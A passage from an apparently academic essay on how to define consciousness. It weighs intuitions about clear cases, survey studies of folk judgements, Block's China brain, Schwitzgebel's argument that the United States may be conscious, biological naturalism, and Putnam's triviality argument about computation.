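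Another commenter, Peli Grietzer, then described a theory that might change Aaronson's mind. It would be simple, and scientists could derive from it which brain activity goes with which experience, such as smelling a rose. They could confirm these predictions by recording people's brains while they smelled roses. But the theory would also imply that bags of potato chips are conscious. Aaronson conceded that such a theory would be evidence that the chips are conscious, but he thought one was close to impossible because it would need a mathematical description of the concept of a rose. Grietzer answered that physics works without a mathematical description of "Johnny throws a ball into a hoop".

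Aaronson's concession suggests that the more ambitious version of the problem is in one way easier. A theory that predicts only whether a system is conscious can be tested on an awake adult just once, while a theory that predicts which experiences the adult has can be tested on every smell, colour and pain the adult can report. After enough successes, it might be reasonable to believe the theory's prediction about potato chips too. But all the successes would concern humans, and another theory might make the same predictions about humans while implying that potato chips are not conscious.

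The concession also suggests that some clear cases are more secure than others. In Grietzer's example, a great deal of evidence about systems that certainly are conscious overturns a judgement that something is not conscious. It is much harder to imagine evidence that would persuade people that nobody has ever been in pain.

### Two kinds of intuition

Rosenthal and Weisberg trust intuition much less than Aaronson does. They think people rely on intuitions about the nature of things only when they have no theory to guide them. Consciousness depends partly on how conscious states interact with nonconscious mental states. Intuitions are based only on subjective appearances, so they can't reveal those interactions. In a fuller version of their chapter, they also object to thought experiments that ask people to imagine a completed science of the brain and then judge whether it would explain consciousness.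 Nobody can imagine a completed science, so the resulting intuitions reflect only what we don't know yet.

Rosenthal and Weisberg are mostly talking about different intuitions from Aaronson's, so they contradict him less than they seem to. Their example of water and H2O concerns an intuition about what a thing could consist of, whereas "There is water in that lake" is a judgement about a case. If chemists had concluded that there was no water in any lake, people would have assumed that they were using "water" to mean something else. Rosenthal and Weisberg themselves require a useful concept of consciousness to keep an informative connection with our pretheoretic understanding, and agreement on the clear cases is the most obvious such connection.

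Theories sometimes correct our judgements about particular cases. Biologists persuaded people that whales aren't fish, but they still counted cod, trout and herring as fish. A theory of consciousness could presumably overturn a few firm judgements in the same way, especially if it explained why people had made the mistake. But if it overturned most of them, it would no longer be a theory of consciousness.

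### What people actually judge

Testing a definition of consciousness against ordinary intuitions requires knowing what those intuitions are. Philosophers usually consult their own and assume that other people share them, but psychologists and experimental philosophers have tried to find out what other people think.

Researchers can't just ask people which things are conscious, because "consciousness" is not really an everyday word. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, notes that it occurs about 21,000 times in a large collection of American English, but roughly 13,000 of those uses come from academic articles and scientific blogs. In a database of conversations with children, "hurt" occurs 4,348 times, while Reuter found only one use of a word like "conscious", by a nine-year-old reading a story. Researchers therefore tend to ask about familiar states such as pain, hunger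 and joy.

In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) surveyed people online about thirteen characters, including a fetus, a baby, an adult man and woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot. In each survey, respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a single question, such as which was more capable of feeling pain, using a five-point scale. The researchers collected 2,399 surveys from 2,040 people.

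The answers covered eighteen mental capacities, which fell into two groups. The first, which the researchers called Experience, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, and accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. The second, Agency, included self-control, memory, planning and thought, and accounted for 8%. People saw God as having much Agency but little Experience. Experience was also related to morality, since the more of it a character seemed to have, the more painful people thought it would be to harm that character (a correlation of 0.85).

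As expected, normal adults came highest on both scales and the dead woman had neither capacity. The fetus and the man in the vegetative state came out around the middle for Experience. The Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007) interprets this as a sign that people disagree about them. So the survey broadly supports the usual list of clear and unclear cases. But comparisons don't show which cases people consider conscious. A person who says that a frog is more capable of pain than a robot might think that both feel pain or that neither does.

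Corporations are a more revealing case, because people readily say that a company wants or intends something. Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) asked people to rate sentences about an imaginary company, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sytsma and Machery report in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness* that sentences about beliefs, intentions and decisions averaged between 5.2 and 6.6, while sentences about experiences, such as excruciating pain or great joy, averaged between 2.1 and 4.7. "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" scored 6.1, but "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" scored 2.8.

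Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, and that they withhold it from corporations because of what corporations are made of. People don't insist on a human body, though. When asked whether a chair that a sorceress had endowed with a mind could feel happy or sad, they gave an average answer of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 1.8 for Acme Corporation.

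Sytsma and Machery's simpler explanation is that corporations can't do the things people associate with joy or pain, such as smiling or crying. They asked students to rate sentences about behaviour in the same way. "Acme Corporation is suing GenCorp" scored 6.2, while "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" scored 1.2. That gap has nothing to do with consciousness, so the original gap might not either. The pairs of sentences about regret have another flaw, because only one sentence in each pair mentions what the regret is about. Reuter describes a later experiment by Adam Arico that varied this detail and the word "feeling" separately. Adding "about the court's ruling" substantially changed how natural a sentence sounded, but adding "feeling" made no difference.

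A fairer test would compare two things that behave alike. Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, gave participants a story about either a normal person or a simple robot called Jimmy. *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (Wyrwa, 2022) explains the design. In one version, Jimmy correctly picked out a red box from boxes of several colours and put it in front of a door. In another, the red box gave Jimmy an electric shock, and Jimmy didn't try to move it again. Participants rated whether Jimmy saw red, or felt pain, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes").

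Philosophers regard seeing red and feeling pain as equally good examples of experience, so they would expect people to attribute both to the robot or neither. According to Reuter, people without philosophical training gave average ratings of 5.15 for seeing red and 2.54 for feeling pain. Participants with a background in philosophy tended to deny even that the robot saw red, with an average rating of 3.48. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people don't share the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness.

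"See" can mean simply "detect", as when a supermarket door "sees" customers, and people may have meant nothing more when they said that Jimmy saw red. When other researchers let participants choose among words such as "detected", "identified" and "saw", only 28% chose "Jimmy saw green". But Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, points out that only 57% chose "saw" for an ordinary human who did the same task, so the format probably discouraged people from choosing it. When Sytsma repeated the study, the figure for the robot rose to 42%, and to more than half when the sentence was "Jimmy saw the blue box". Replacing "see" with "experience" in the original question made little difference, although "experience" may be no clearer to people who have never read any philosophy.

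Wyrwa's more basic objection is that two kinds of mental state are too few to show whether someone has a general concept of experience. A proper test would have to cover smells, sounds, emotions, mental images and so on, along with mental states that philosophers do not regard as experiences. The present evidence leaves open whether people have such a concept.

Whether people have the general concept may not matter much for testing definitions. They clearly think that babies, adults and other mammals feel pain and that corpses don't, and a definition has to respect that. But the robot studies suggest that machines were never quite as clear a case as rocks. In 2014 Aaronson listed existing computers among unconscious things, whereas Bayne and colleagues now include AI systems among the doubtful cases. A definition made to fit the 2014 list might therefore include a judgement that fewer people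 would make today.

### What people say they mean

People can agree on which things are conscious and still have a lot of confusion about what the word means. *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term* describes informal interviews that Critch conducted between 2008 and 2018 with dozens of people, mostly academics in cognitive science, AI and mathematics. The interviews usually lasted one to three hours. Critch began by asking "Are you conscious?" and then "How can you tell?" Nearly everyone said that they could just tell. Critch then asked them to attend to whatever they could tell was there and describe its structure in enough detail that someone could in principle check for it in another mind.

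Critch remembers seventeen different answers from about thirty conversations. About three people described introspection, in which one part of the mind examines another, and about three described a sense that their lives had a purpose. Others described pleasure and pain, feeling awake, knowing where their limbs are, or sensing that words have meanings. One person described the sense of balance. When Critch told people about the other answers, more than 80% seemed surprised.

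Critch took few notes, reports all this from memory, and doesn't claim that the sample was representative. The method also encouraged disagreement. When people answered with words like "awareness" or "experience", Critch pushed them to be more specific, often several times. These questions discouraged people from mentioning what it is like to experience the world, an answer that one reader was surprised nobody had given. Thirty people asked what furniture is would probably also give a wide range of answers if they weren't allowed to say "things like tables and chairs".

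The interviews are therefore weak evidence that people refer to different things. They are better evidence that people's theories about what they refer to are unreliable, which is a good reason to calibrate a definition against people's judgements about cases rather than the descriptions they give when pressed.

### Is common sense consistent?

Calibrating the judgements would not help if they contradicted each other. Schwitzgebel argues that common sense about the mind is incoherent, so any consistent and detailed account of the mind must violate some of it. He calls his position "crazyism" because it implies that some view that sounds crazy must be true, though we do not know which one.

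Schwitzgebel's evidence is partly historical. Philosophers have defended materialism, dualism and the view that everything is mental, and whenever they have worked out the details, the result has been bizarre. If common sense were coherent, somebody would probably have found an account that respected all of it. He also finds this failure unsurprising, because people acquired their ideas about minds by dealing with each other and with familiar animals, and those ideas never had to form a consistent system that covered every possible case.

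One of his examples is the question of which creatures are conscious. Either only humans are, or everything is, or there is a sharp line somewhere in between, or there are creatures for which the question has no definite answer. He thinks that all four options are hard to believe. We can turn the example into an explicit contradiction:

1. A healthy, awake adult is conscious.
2. A bacterium is not conscious.
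3. There is a series of possible creatures leading from the bacterium to the adult, each almost exactly like the next.
4. A tiny difference between two creatures can't make one conscious and the other not.
5. Every creature either is conscious or is not, with nothing in between.

If the series starts with a creature that isn't conscious and ends with one that is, and each creature either is or isn't conscious, then somewhere in the series there must be two neighbours, only one of which is conscious. That contradicts the fourth claim. So at least one of the five claims is false, even though each sounds reasonable.

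The first two claims are judgements about clear cases, while the fourth and fifth are general principles. Rejecting either principle removes the contradiction. A definition could draw a sharp line or allow borderline cases and still be right about the adult and the bacterium.

A list of firm judgements about whether particular systems are conscious cannot contradict itself as long as no system is listed as both conscious and not conscious. Objectivity also requires the verdict to follow from a system's physical description, so exact physical duplicates must receive the same verdict. These judgements would therefore conflict with objectivity if people firmly believed that a person was conscious and that an exact physical duplicate of that person was not.

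In a study by Sytsma and Snater that Reuter describes, people imagined that scientists had made an exact physical copy of them, including the brain. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 4.25 to the statement that the copy would feel pain when injured, and 3.98 to the statement that it would dream. An average near the middle could mean that most people are unsure or that they are sharply divided. Either way, there is no firm common judgement for a definition to violate.

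Common sense does seem unreliable about general principles. When researchers described a wounded soldier who feels nothing until the battle is over, 70.2% of participants said that the soldier had pain during the battle and did not feel it, though many philosophers think it obvious that nobody can have a pain without feeling it. In another study that Reuter reports, 81% agreed that brain activity fully explains pain, which is hard to reconcile with the doubts about whether a perfect copy of the brain would produce any pain. These were different groups of people, so no individual necessarily held contradictory views. But it would be hard to identify shared beliefs about the nature of pain on which to base a definition.

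Schwitzgebel's argument therefore doesn't show that a definition must get a clear case wrong. The best reply on his behalf is that a definition that only lists cases isn't worth having, because we couldn't use it to decide whether the snail is conscious. A definition needs a general principle to cover new cases, and that principle may conflict with our intuitions about the old ones. For example, Schwitzgebel has argued that if the right kind of organisation is enough for consciousness, the United States is probably conscious, because its citizens exchange huge amounts of information and respond together to what happens around them. Most people are as sure that the United States has no experiences of its own as they are about almost anything on Aaronson's list.

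One could avoid that result by dropping the principle and requiring, say, living nerve cells in a single body. But then intelligent Martians with different insides could not be conscious, which many people would also find hard to accept. The history of such attempts gives some reason to expect that every general rule will conflict with some intuition, but it doesn't prove this, because it only covers the rules philosophers have thought of so far.

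## Definitions by function and by biological make-up

A general rule for deciding what is conscious could be based on what a system does or what it is made of. Functionalists think that only organisation matters, so a machine could be conscious if its parts affected one another in the right way. Biological naturalists think that a conscious system also has to be alive. It seems that engineers or biologists could check either condition by examining the system, which they can't do with Nagel's phrase or Schwitzgebel's examples.

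### Functionalism

According to functionalism, to be conscious is to have states that play certain causal roles, whatever those states are made of. Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its resting state, the machine dispenses a Coke for a dime. If it receives a nickel instead, it dispenses nothing and enters a second state. In that state, it dispenses a Coke for another nickel, or a Coke and a nickel in change for a dime, and then returns to its resting state. Being in the second state amounts to having five cents of credit, no matter whether gears, transistors or a person hidden in the box keeps track of it.

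Functionalists think that pain is a state of this sort, with far more connections. Block uses a toy theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Replacing "pain" and "worry" with variables turns the theory into a definition:

*x is in pain if and only if there are two states, F and G, such that skin damage causes F, F causes both G and a cry of "ouch", G causes a wrinkled brow, and x is in F.*

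This definition isn't circular, because its right-hand side mentions only skin, sounds, brows and causes. The same method works for any psychological theory, however long, if each mental state gets its own variable. An engineer could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow and a recording of "ouch", but nobody would think it was in pain, so functionalists need to start from a much better theory.

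Two prominent scientific theories offer candidates. In global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s, the brain runs many specialised processes at once, such as recognising faces and planning movements. They compete for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winning information to the rest. As a definition, this becomes:

*A system is conscious if and only if it has specialised processors that compete for access to a shared workspace, and the workspace is broadcasting information back to them.*

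The other candidate is higher-order theory, which becomes:

*A system is conscious if and only if it is in some mental state and represents itself as being in that state.*

Both definitions classify the easiest cases correctly. A driver who sees a red light is aware of seeing it and can use that information to brake, remember and speak, while a rock can do none of this.

Harder cases depend on how we interpret terms that the definitions leave vague. For example, newborn babies probably aren't conscious if representing oneself as seeing red requires a concept of seeing, but an ordinary laptop may be conscious if it requires only an internal signal that tracks another internal signal.

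### The population of China

Block imagines a body that looks human but has no brain. Radio links connect its nerves to the population of China, which had about a billion people at the time. Satellites display a letter that everyone can see, and each citizen has one simple instruction, such as "if the letter is G and input 17 comes on, press button 191 and change the letter to M". By following their instructions, the citizens together reproduce the functional organisation of a particular person's mind for an hour.

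If that organisation is enough for consciousness, the whole system is conscious, in addition to the billion people in it, and it has a headache whenever the person it copies would have one. Block thinks there is at least serious doubt whether there is anything it is like to be this system.

A billion people would be far too few, because each instruction covers one combination of an input and a state of the whole system. A mind with only thirty on/off components would have more than a billion possible states. But the argument requires only that such a system be possible in principle.

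One objection is that nothing could share a person's organisation for just an hour, because that organisation also determines how the person would react to a week of boredom. Block answers that organisation consists in what a system *would* do given other inputs, so a system can have it even for an instant. Another objection is that the crowd would work too slowly to hold a conversation. Block replies that we might meet aliens who seemed almost motionless until time-lapse films showed them chatting. It would be strange to deny that they had minds because they were slow.

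A better objection is that a brain doesn't look capable of experience either, so if grey tissue can feel pain, perhaps a crowd can too. Block answers that we know brains can support experiences because we have both, whereas we have no such evidence about the crowd. We also can't infer pain from the artificial body's screams, since its designers built it to scream whenever a person would. These points explain why it is reasonable to treat the two cases differently, but the crowd could still be conscious without our being able to tell.

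Block also considers what would follow if X-rays showed thousands of trained fleas in his own head, each carrying out one instruction. He replies that someone who is sure of having experiences, but doubts that flea-headed people have them, should doubt that their own head contains fleas. This is logically sound, but if the X-rays were genuine, nearly everyone would conclude that fleas can support consciousness rather than that they had never felt anything. The intuition about China is therefore less secure than our confidence in our own experiences, and a functionalist could reasonably reject it if there were enough other reasons to accept functionalism.

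### Too loose or too strict

Functionalists who want to exclude the crowd can make the definition stricter. Block calls a theory "liberal" if it attributes minds to things that lack them and "chauvinist" if it denies minds to things that have them. He argues that every attempt to avoid liberalism leads to chauvinism.

Replacing everyday beliefs about pain with a detailed scientific psychology of human beings is the obvious way to make the definition stricter, but it could exclude minds that work differently from ours. Suppose we meet Martians who enjoy our films, write novels and publish in our philosophy journals. Psychologists then discover that Martians calculate answers each time instead of storing them in memory as humans do, and reason from a few axioms and many rules instead of many axioms and a few rules. A definition based on human psychology would imply that Martians have no minds,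 which seems absurd.

Even the stricter definition may not exclude the crowd. The crowd's organisers could give the citizens new instructions that reproduce human information processing in full detail. Whatever psychologists discovered about how people process information would then be true of the crowd too, but it would still be doubtful whether the crowd felt anything.

The same difficulty arises over inputs and outputs. Requiring them to be nerve impulses excludes any creature without nerves, and requiring them to be movements of arms and legs excludes intelligent snakes. A definition could avoid this by leaving the kind of inputs and outputs unspecified. But then a rich enough hobbyist might manipulate the economy of Bolivia until its credits, debits and growth rates affected one another just as a person's mental states do. Block takes it as given that the economy could not have mental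 states. A functionalist might reply that such a contrived correspondence isn't enough for the economy to carry out the computation, but that reply requires an account of what it takes to implement a computation.

Block allows one way out of the dilemma, in which scientists study many kinds of creature from many worlds, starting with those that intuitively have minds, and find laws that cover all of them. A definition based on this "universal psychology" could include Martians and exclude Bolivia. Block thinks nobody can tell yet whether universal psychology is possible, and he expects that even if it is, the mental status of many possible creatures would remain indeterminate. His dilemma is therefore a challenge to find the right level of detail. He supports it with counterexamples to the proposals made so far, but doesn't prove that no level of detail would work.

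### Very small systems

Functional definitions face a different problem with extremely simple systems than with the enormously complicated crowd in China. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, discusses the small network argument that a handful of interacting neurons can often meet the essential conditions of a theory of consciousness. In an example from Doerig and colleagues, two outer neurons connect to a small workspace whose neurons send signals back and forth. This network satisfies the functional criteria of global workspace theory.

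Higher-order definitions seem to have a similar problem. Suppose a thermostat has one unit that switches on when the room is cold and another that switches on when the first unit does. If the first unit's state counts as mental and the second unit represents it, the thermostat is conscious by these definitions. Higher-order theorists will deny that either condition is met, but they then have to say what makes something a mental state or a representation. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, complains that most of them say too little about the lower-order states for anyone to apply their theories to unfamiliar systems.

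Albantakis thinks that theorists must either accept that very simple systems are conscious, if only minimally, or add further conditions, such as a minimum size, a minimum complexity or a requirement that the system be biological. Supporters of global workspace theory generally resist calling a toy workspace conscious. Albantakis considers it unscientific to add conditions that only avoid an uncomfortable result and explain nothing else.

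Albantakis works on integrated information theory, whose supporters take the second option, so the choice as she presents it favours her side. An extra condition needn't be arbitrary. A single water molecule isn't liquid, but the definition of a liquid doesn't need a minimum number of molecules, because being liquid depends on how molecules move past one another. Consciousness may similarly depend on something that happens only in large workspaces. Nobody has identified what that is, so a minimum of a million neurons is currently no better justified than a minimum of a thousand.

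Some theorists avoid the choice by claiming only that global broadcasting is sufficient for consciousness in healthy human adults. This doesn't imply that toy networks are conscious, but it also implies nothing about snails, infants or machines, so it isn't a definition of consciousness.

### The United States

Schwitzgebel's argument about the United States begins with materialism, the view that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised, not because they have immaterial souls. Materialists usually accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens who talked and behaved like us would be too.

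He then describes two species of alien. "Supersquids" have brains spread across a thousand limbs, which can detach and swim away while still exchanging signals at the speed of light. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths and appreciate Shakespeare, but their heads contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and no single insect understands Shakespeare. Both species discuss their feelings as people do. If they are conscious, a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and its parts can be animals. The rabbit example shows that a conscious being also needn't be very intelligent.

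Schwitzgebel argues that the United States, though made up of separate animals with gaps between them, is at least as sophisticated as a rabbit. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or about 10¹⁴ connections in total. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of what those cells detect counts as information passing between people, the country also has about 10¹⁴ connections.

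This count is generous, since looking at a wall that someone painted is hardly like receiving a signal from a neighbouring neuron. But Schwitzgebel grants that quantity isn't enough, since even an enormous download wouldn't be conscious, and points out that the United States also pursues goals and monitors itself. It watches for asteroids, its army goes around mountains, and it counts its own members through the Census Bureau.

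Materialists could look for something that brains have and the United States lacks. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that human consciousness depends on neurons exchanging large amounts of information in very close synchrony, which citizens can't do. Schwitzgebel replies that requiring this for all consciousness would exclude planet-sized aliens who thought slowly but otherwise resembled us. Requiring language would be worse, since it would exclude dogs and babies but perhaps not the United States, because Congress passes resolutions in English.

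Chalmers suggested a more promising difference, without endorsing it. The country's abilities may come mostly from those of individual citizens and only slightly from how the citizens interact. For much the same reason, a mammoth with two intelligent pilots in its hump wouldn't seem to have a mind of its own. Schwitzgebel answers that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may likewise come mostly from one part of its brain, which then passes on the result. That is a fair point against workspace theorists, who describe the brain this way. Still, a citizen who leaves the country can go on writing novels, while a rabbit's visual system can do little by itself. A definition using this difference would have to specify how much of a system's ability may come from its parts, but it would at least give a reason for treating the rabbit and the country differently.

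Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether he has given reasons to believe that the United States is conscious, challenged materialists to find a better criterion, or shown that people should be wary of universal theories of consciousness. The challenge alone is a problem for functional definitions, because no widely accepted one clearly explains why the country wouldn't be conscious.

### Conscious systems inside conscious systems

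If the United States is conscious, it contains hundreds of millions of other conscious beings. The same kind of nesting can occur within one brain, since the whole brain and several overlapping parts of it might each satisfy the workspace definition. Albantakis notes that global workspace theory has no principle for deciding which of them count. Taken literally, the definition might imply that one person's brain contains several conscious beings.

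The philosopher Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, tried to prevent this by stipulating that no organism that can feel pain can be divided into parts that can each feel pain. He wanted to rule out swarms of bees as single subjects of pain. Block points out that if the rule applies only when every part can feel pain, it doesn't exclude Block's own example, because the artificial body has parts that feel nothing. And if one part that can feel pain is enough to disqualify the whole, the rule implies that people with sentient parasites can't feel pain.

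The best version of Putnam's rule forbids only conscious parts that play a crucial role in the system's organisation. Block's counterexample is a region of space where people smaller than electrons fly spaceships in formations that perfectly imitate the particles of ordinary matter. After a few years of eating and breathing this imitation matter, a human colonist would consist mostly of spaceships. Putnam's rule implies that the colonist would no longer feel pain, which is hard to believe because the colonist's neurons would work exactly as before.

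Under integrated information theory, only the system that integrates the most information is conscious, and the systems nested inside it are not. Schwitzgebel objects that a sufficiently complicated election could integrate more information than any voter's brain. At some point, one more postal vote would then make every voter unconscious, although none of them would behave any differently.

Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, defends a more refined principle for excluding groups from consciousness. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, replies that the principle may not exclude the groups that actually exist, that it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members' heads, and that the only reason to adopt it seems to be to avoid the unwelcome result.

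One could also accept nesting, where one conscious being contains another. This isn't contradictory, and pregnancy may already be an example. But a definition would then have to allow for conscious beings that nobody has ever noticed, including some inside our own heads. It would fit our intuitions much less well, though it would remain as consistent and objective as before.

### Definitions that require life

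People who doubt that the crowd in China is conscious often suspect it is made of the wrong things. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He doesn't claim to have proved this, and he mainly argues against the assumption that running the right program on a digital computer would be enough for consciousness.

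Part of Seth's case is that brains have no clear boundary between software and hardware. Engineers keep the two separate in computers, so the same program can run on many machines. In a brain, the signalling molecule nitric oxide spreads freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire both to carry signals and to help keep themselves alive by preventing a build-up of damaging chemicals, and Seth doubts that anyone could copy one role without the other.

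Seth also stresses the difference between simulating a process and producing it. A computer that simulates a rainstorm doesn't get wet. This comparison applies to consciousness only if consciousness is more like rain than arithmetic, since a computer that simulates addition does add. Seth accepts this, and uses the example to show that people who expect a simulated brain to be conscious are assuming that consciousness is a kind of computation.

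The positive case starts from the theory that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the body itself, and their main purpose is to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks that emotions and the sense of being a self depend on this regulation, and that it extends down to single cells. Unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not itself, a cell constantly rebuilds its own components and maintains its own boundary, a process known as autopoiesis.

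This may well explain why human experience is so concerned with the body, but it is weaker evidence that only living things could have experiences. Lungs evolved to keep animals alive, but a machine can also oxygenate blood. Kleiner adds in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If one of these properties is what matters for consciousness, a definition should mention it instead of life.

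Seth's view also isn't yet a definition, because it doesn't determine *which* living systems are conscious. Including all of them would make bacteria conscious. A natural way to complete it is to add one of the functional conditions, for example:

*A system is conscious if and only if it is alive and has a workspace that is broadcasting information to specialised processors.*

The added requirement excludes the economy of Bolivia and toy networks on a computer. But a few living neurons in a dish could form a tiny workspace, so small systems remain a problem. The requirement also may not exclude the United States. Schwitzgebel argues that the country maintains itself much as an organism does, with farmers who feed it and soldiers who defend it, and that it came into existence when Great Britain split. A definition based on life has to explain why this is only a metaphor, as most people would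 say it is.

### Silicon aliens and replaced neurons

If consciousness requires neurons, aliens with silicon brains would have no experiences, even if they wrote poetry, mourned their dead and argued about whether humans are conscious. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel draws on work with Jeremy Pober to argue that this would make humans suspiciously special. Sophisticated creatures made of many different materials have plausibly evolved across the universe, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if only those built like us were conscious.

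The argument is much stronger against requiring neurons than against requiring life. Creatures that evolved would presumably be alive, and Seth allows that life need not be based on carbon. If the aliens grow and continually rebuild their own parts, they could be conscious on his view. Manufactured silicon beings that do none of this but are just as good at poetry are a harder case, because a definition that requires life excludes them no matter how they behave.

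Biological naturalists could say that such beings are impossible because nothing lifeless could behave with the sophistication of even a frog. That is a prediction about engineering, and Schwitzgebel sees little reason to expect it to hold. Or they could say that lifeless beings might match us in learning, conversation and long-term planning and still feel nothing. Consciousness would then make no difference to any of the abilities that people normally associate with it. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule this out, but thinks that anyone who believes it needs to argue for it. It is unclear how firmly ordinary people would disagree, because the surveys in which they doubted that a simple robot could feel pain don't show what they would think of a silicon being that could write poetry.

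Gradual neuron replacement is a more direct test because it begins with someone who is certainly conscious. In this thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's brain cells one at a time with silicon devices that respond to every input exactly as the original cells did. The person's behaviour never changes, and they still complain of toothache once their brain is entirely silicon. It seems unlikely that replacing any single cell would end the person's consciousness, and it also seems strange that consciousness could fade while the person went on sincerely describing it. Functionalists conclude that the person is conscious throughout.

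Block objects that the neuron-replacement argument begs the question, since if consciousness depends on biology, it would fade as the cells disappeared. The person might not notice, because experience can change without being experienced as changing. Other critics, including the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, doubt that silicon devices could replace neurons as exactly as the argument requires. Neurons affect one another through their chemistry, electric fields and precise timing, so the new brain would work differently and the person might start to behave differently. Seth thinks that little follows from imagining a replacement that is probably impossible under the laws of nature.

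That is a reasonable point about the prospects for conscious machines, but it doesn't defend a definition, which must correctly classify possible cases as well as actual ones. If exact replacement is impossible, functional and biological definitions may classify every brain that could ever exist in the same way and still differ on what consciousness is.

The example also shows that "alive" is less precise than it looks. After the last operation, the patient still has a living heart, skin and gut. If a living body is enough, the patient remains conscious with a silicon brain, and a biological definition gives the same answer as a functional one. If the brain cells have to be alive, the definition must specify how many, and the patient's consciousness may depend on a single operation that changes nothing the patient says or does.

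## Whether carrying out a computation is an objective property

Silicon brains, crowds in China and the economy of Bolivia all raise the same problem for functionalists, who need to say when a physical system really carries out a computation. Philosophers call this relation between the system and the computation implementation. It matters because of what *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* calls the thesis of computational sufficiency, that the right kind of computational structure is enough for having a mind. Someone who accepts this thesis, and also thinks that nothing else could produce consciousness, can define it as follows:

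*A system is conscious if and only if it implements a computation of kind C.*

Even if somebody discovered what C is, the definition would be objective only if there were a fact about which computations each system implements. If a laptop implements C under one engineer's description but not under another's, and neither engineer is mistaken, they will disagree about whether the laptop is conscious, and no measurement will settle it.

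### A rock and a logic gate

A rock warming in the sun passes through four physical states, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we count r1 and r3 as A, and r2 and r4 as B, the rock goes through the sequence A, B, A, B, the same sequence as an abstract machine that alternates between two states. If we instead count r1 as A and the other three as B, the rock matches a machine that moves from A to B and stays there.

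The other example is an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. Engineers usually let high voltage stand for "true", but they could equally use low voltage.

| Inputs and output | If high means true | If low means true |
|---|---|---|
| low, low → low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low, high → low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
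| high, low → low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high, high → high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

In the middle column, the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. In the right-hand column, the output is true when at least one input is true, so the gate computes OR.

The gate is a better candidate than the rock for computing something, because it gives the right output for every possible input on either reading, while the rock matches the alternating machine only because of what happened on one sunny morning. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* examines whether theories of implementation can avoid implying that one system implements several automata at once. If each automaton were enough for a mind, one system would apparently have several minds, and Shagrir has argued in other work that such cases undermine computational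 sufficiency.

### Putnam's triviality argument

Hilary Putnam, who had helped to found functionalism, turned the rock example into a general argument against it in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them, like Block's Coke machine. Putnam started with automata that take no inputs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

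1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from natural clocks keeps reaching it and changing it slightly.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes. Let s1 be the set of all the total states that a rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on. By step 1, these sets do not overlap.
3. Choose any automaton without inputs, such as the one that alternates between A and B. In seven steps it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
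4. Say that the rock is in state a whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state b whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6.
5. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. Given the rock's surroundings, the laws of physics determine that each state leads to the next.
6. So the rock implements the automaton. The same method works for any other object, period and automaton without inputs.

If this is right, and implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind, then a rock has every kind of mind that such an automaton could produce. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar.

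If a system implements an automaton whenever *some* mapping exists from the system's states to the automaton's, then a rock implements every automaton, regardless of the observer. This doesn't quite show that computation depends on the observer, though people often conclude that it does. A definition of consciousness based on this notion of implementation would be objective, but it would fit our intuitions terribly, since it would count rocks as conscious. Implementation depends on an observer only if someone tries to avoid this result by saying that the rock implements whatever computation a person has mapped onto it. A functionalist therefore has to limit which mappings count without mentioning anyone's purposes.

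### What the system would have done

Chalmers objects that the rock merely happened to go through the right sequence of states. To implement a rule that A leads to B, a system must be such that *whenever* it is in a state corresponding to A, it moves to one corresponding to B, however it got there. He doesn't rely on the more obvious restriction of forbidding artificial states such as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule them out.

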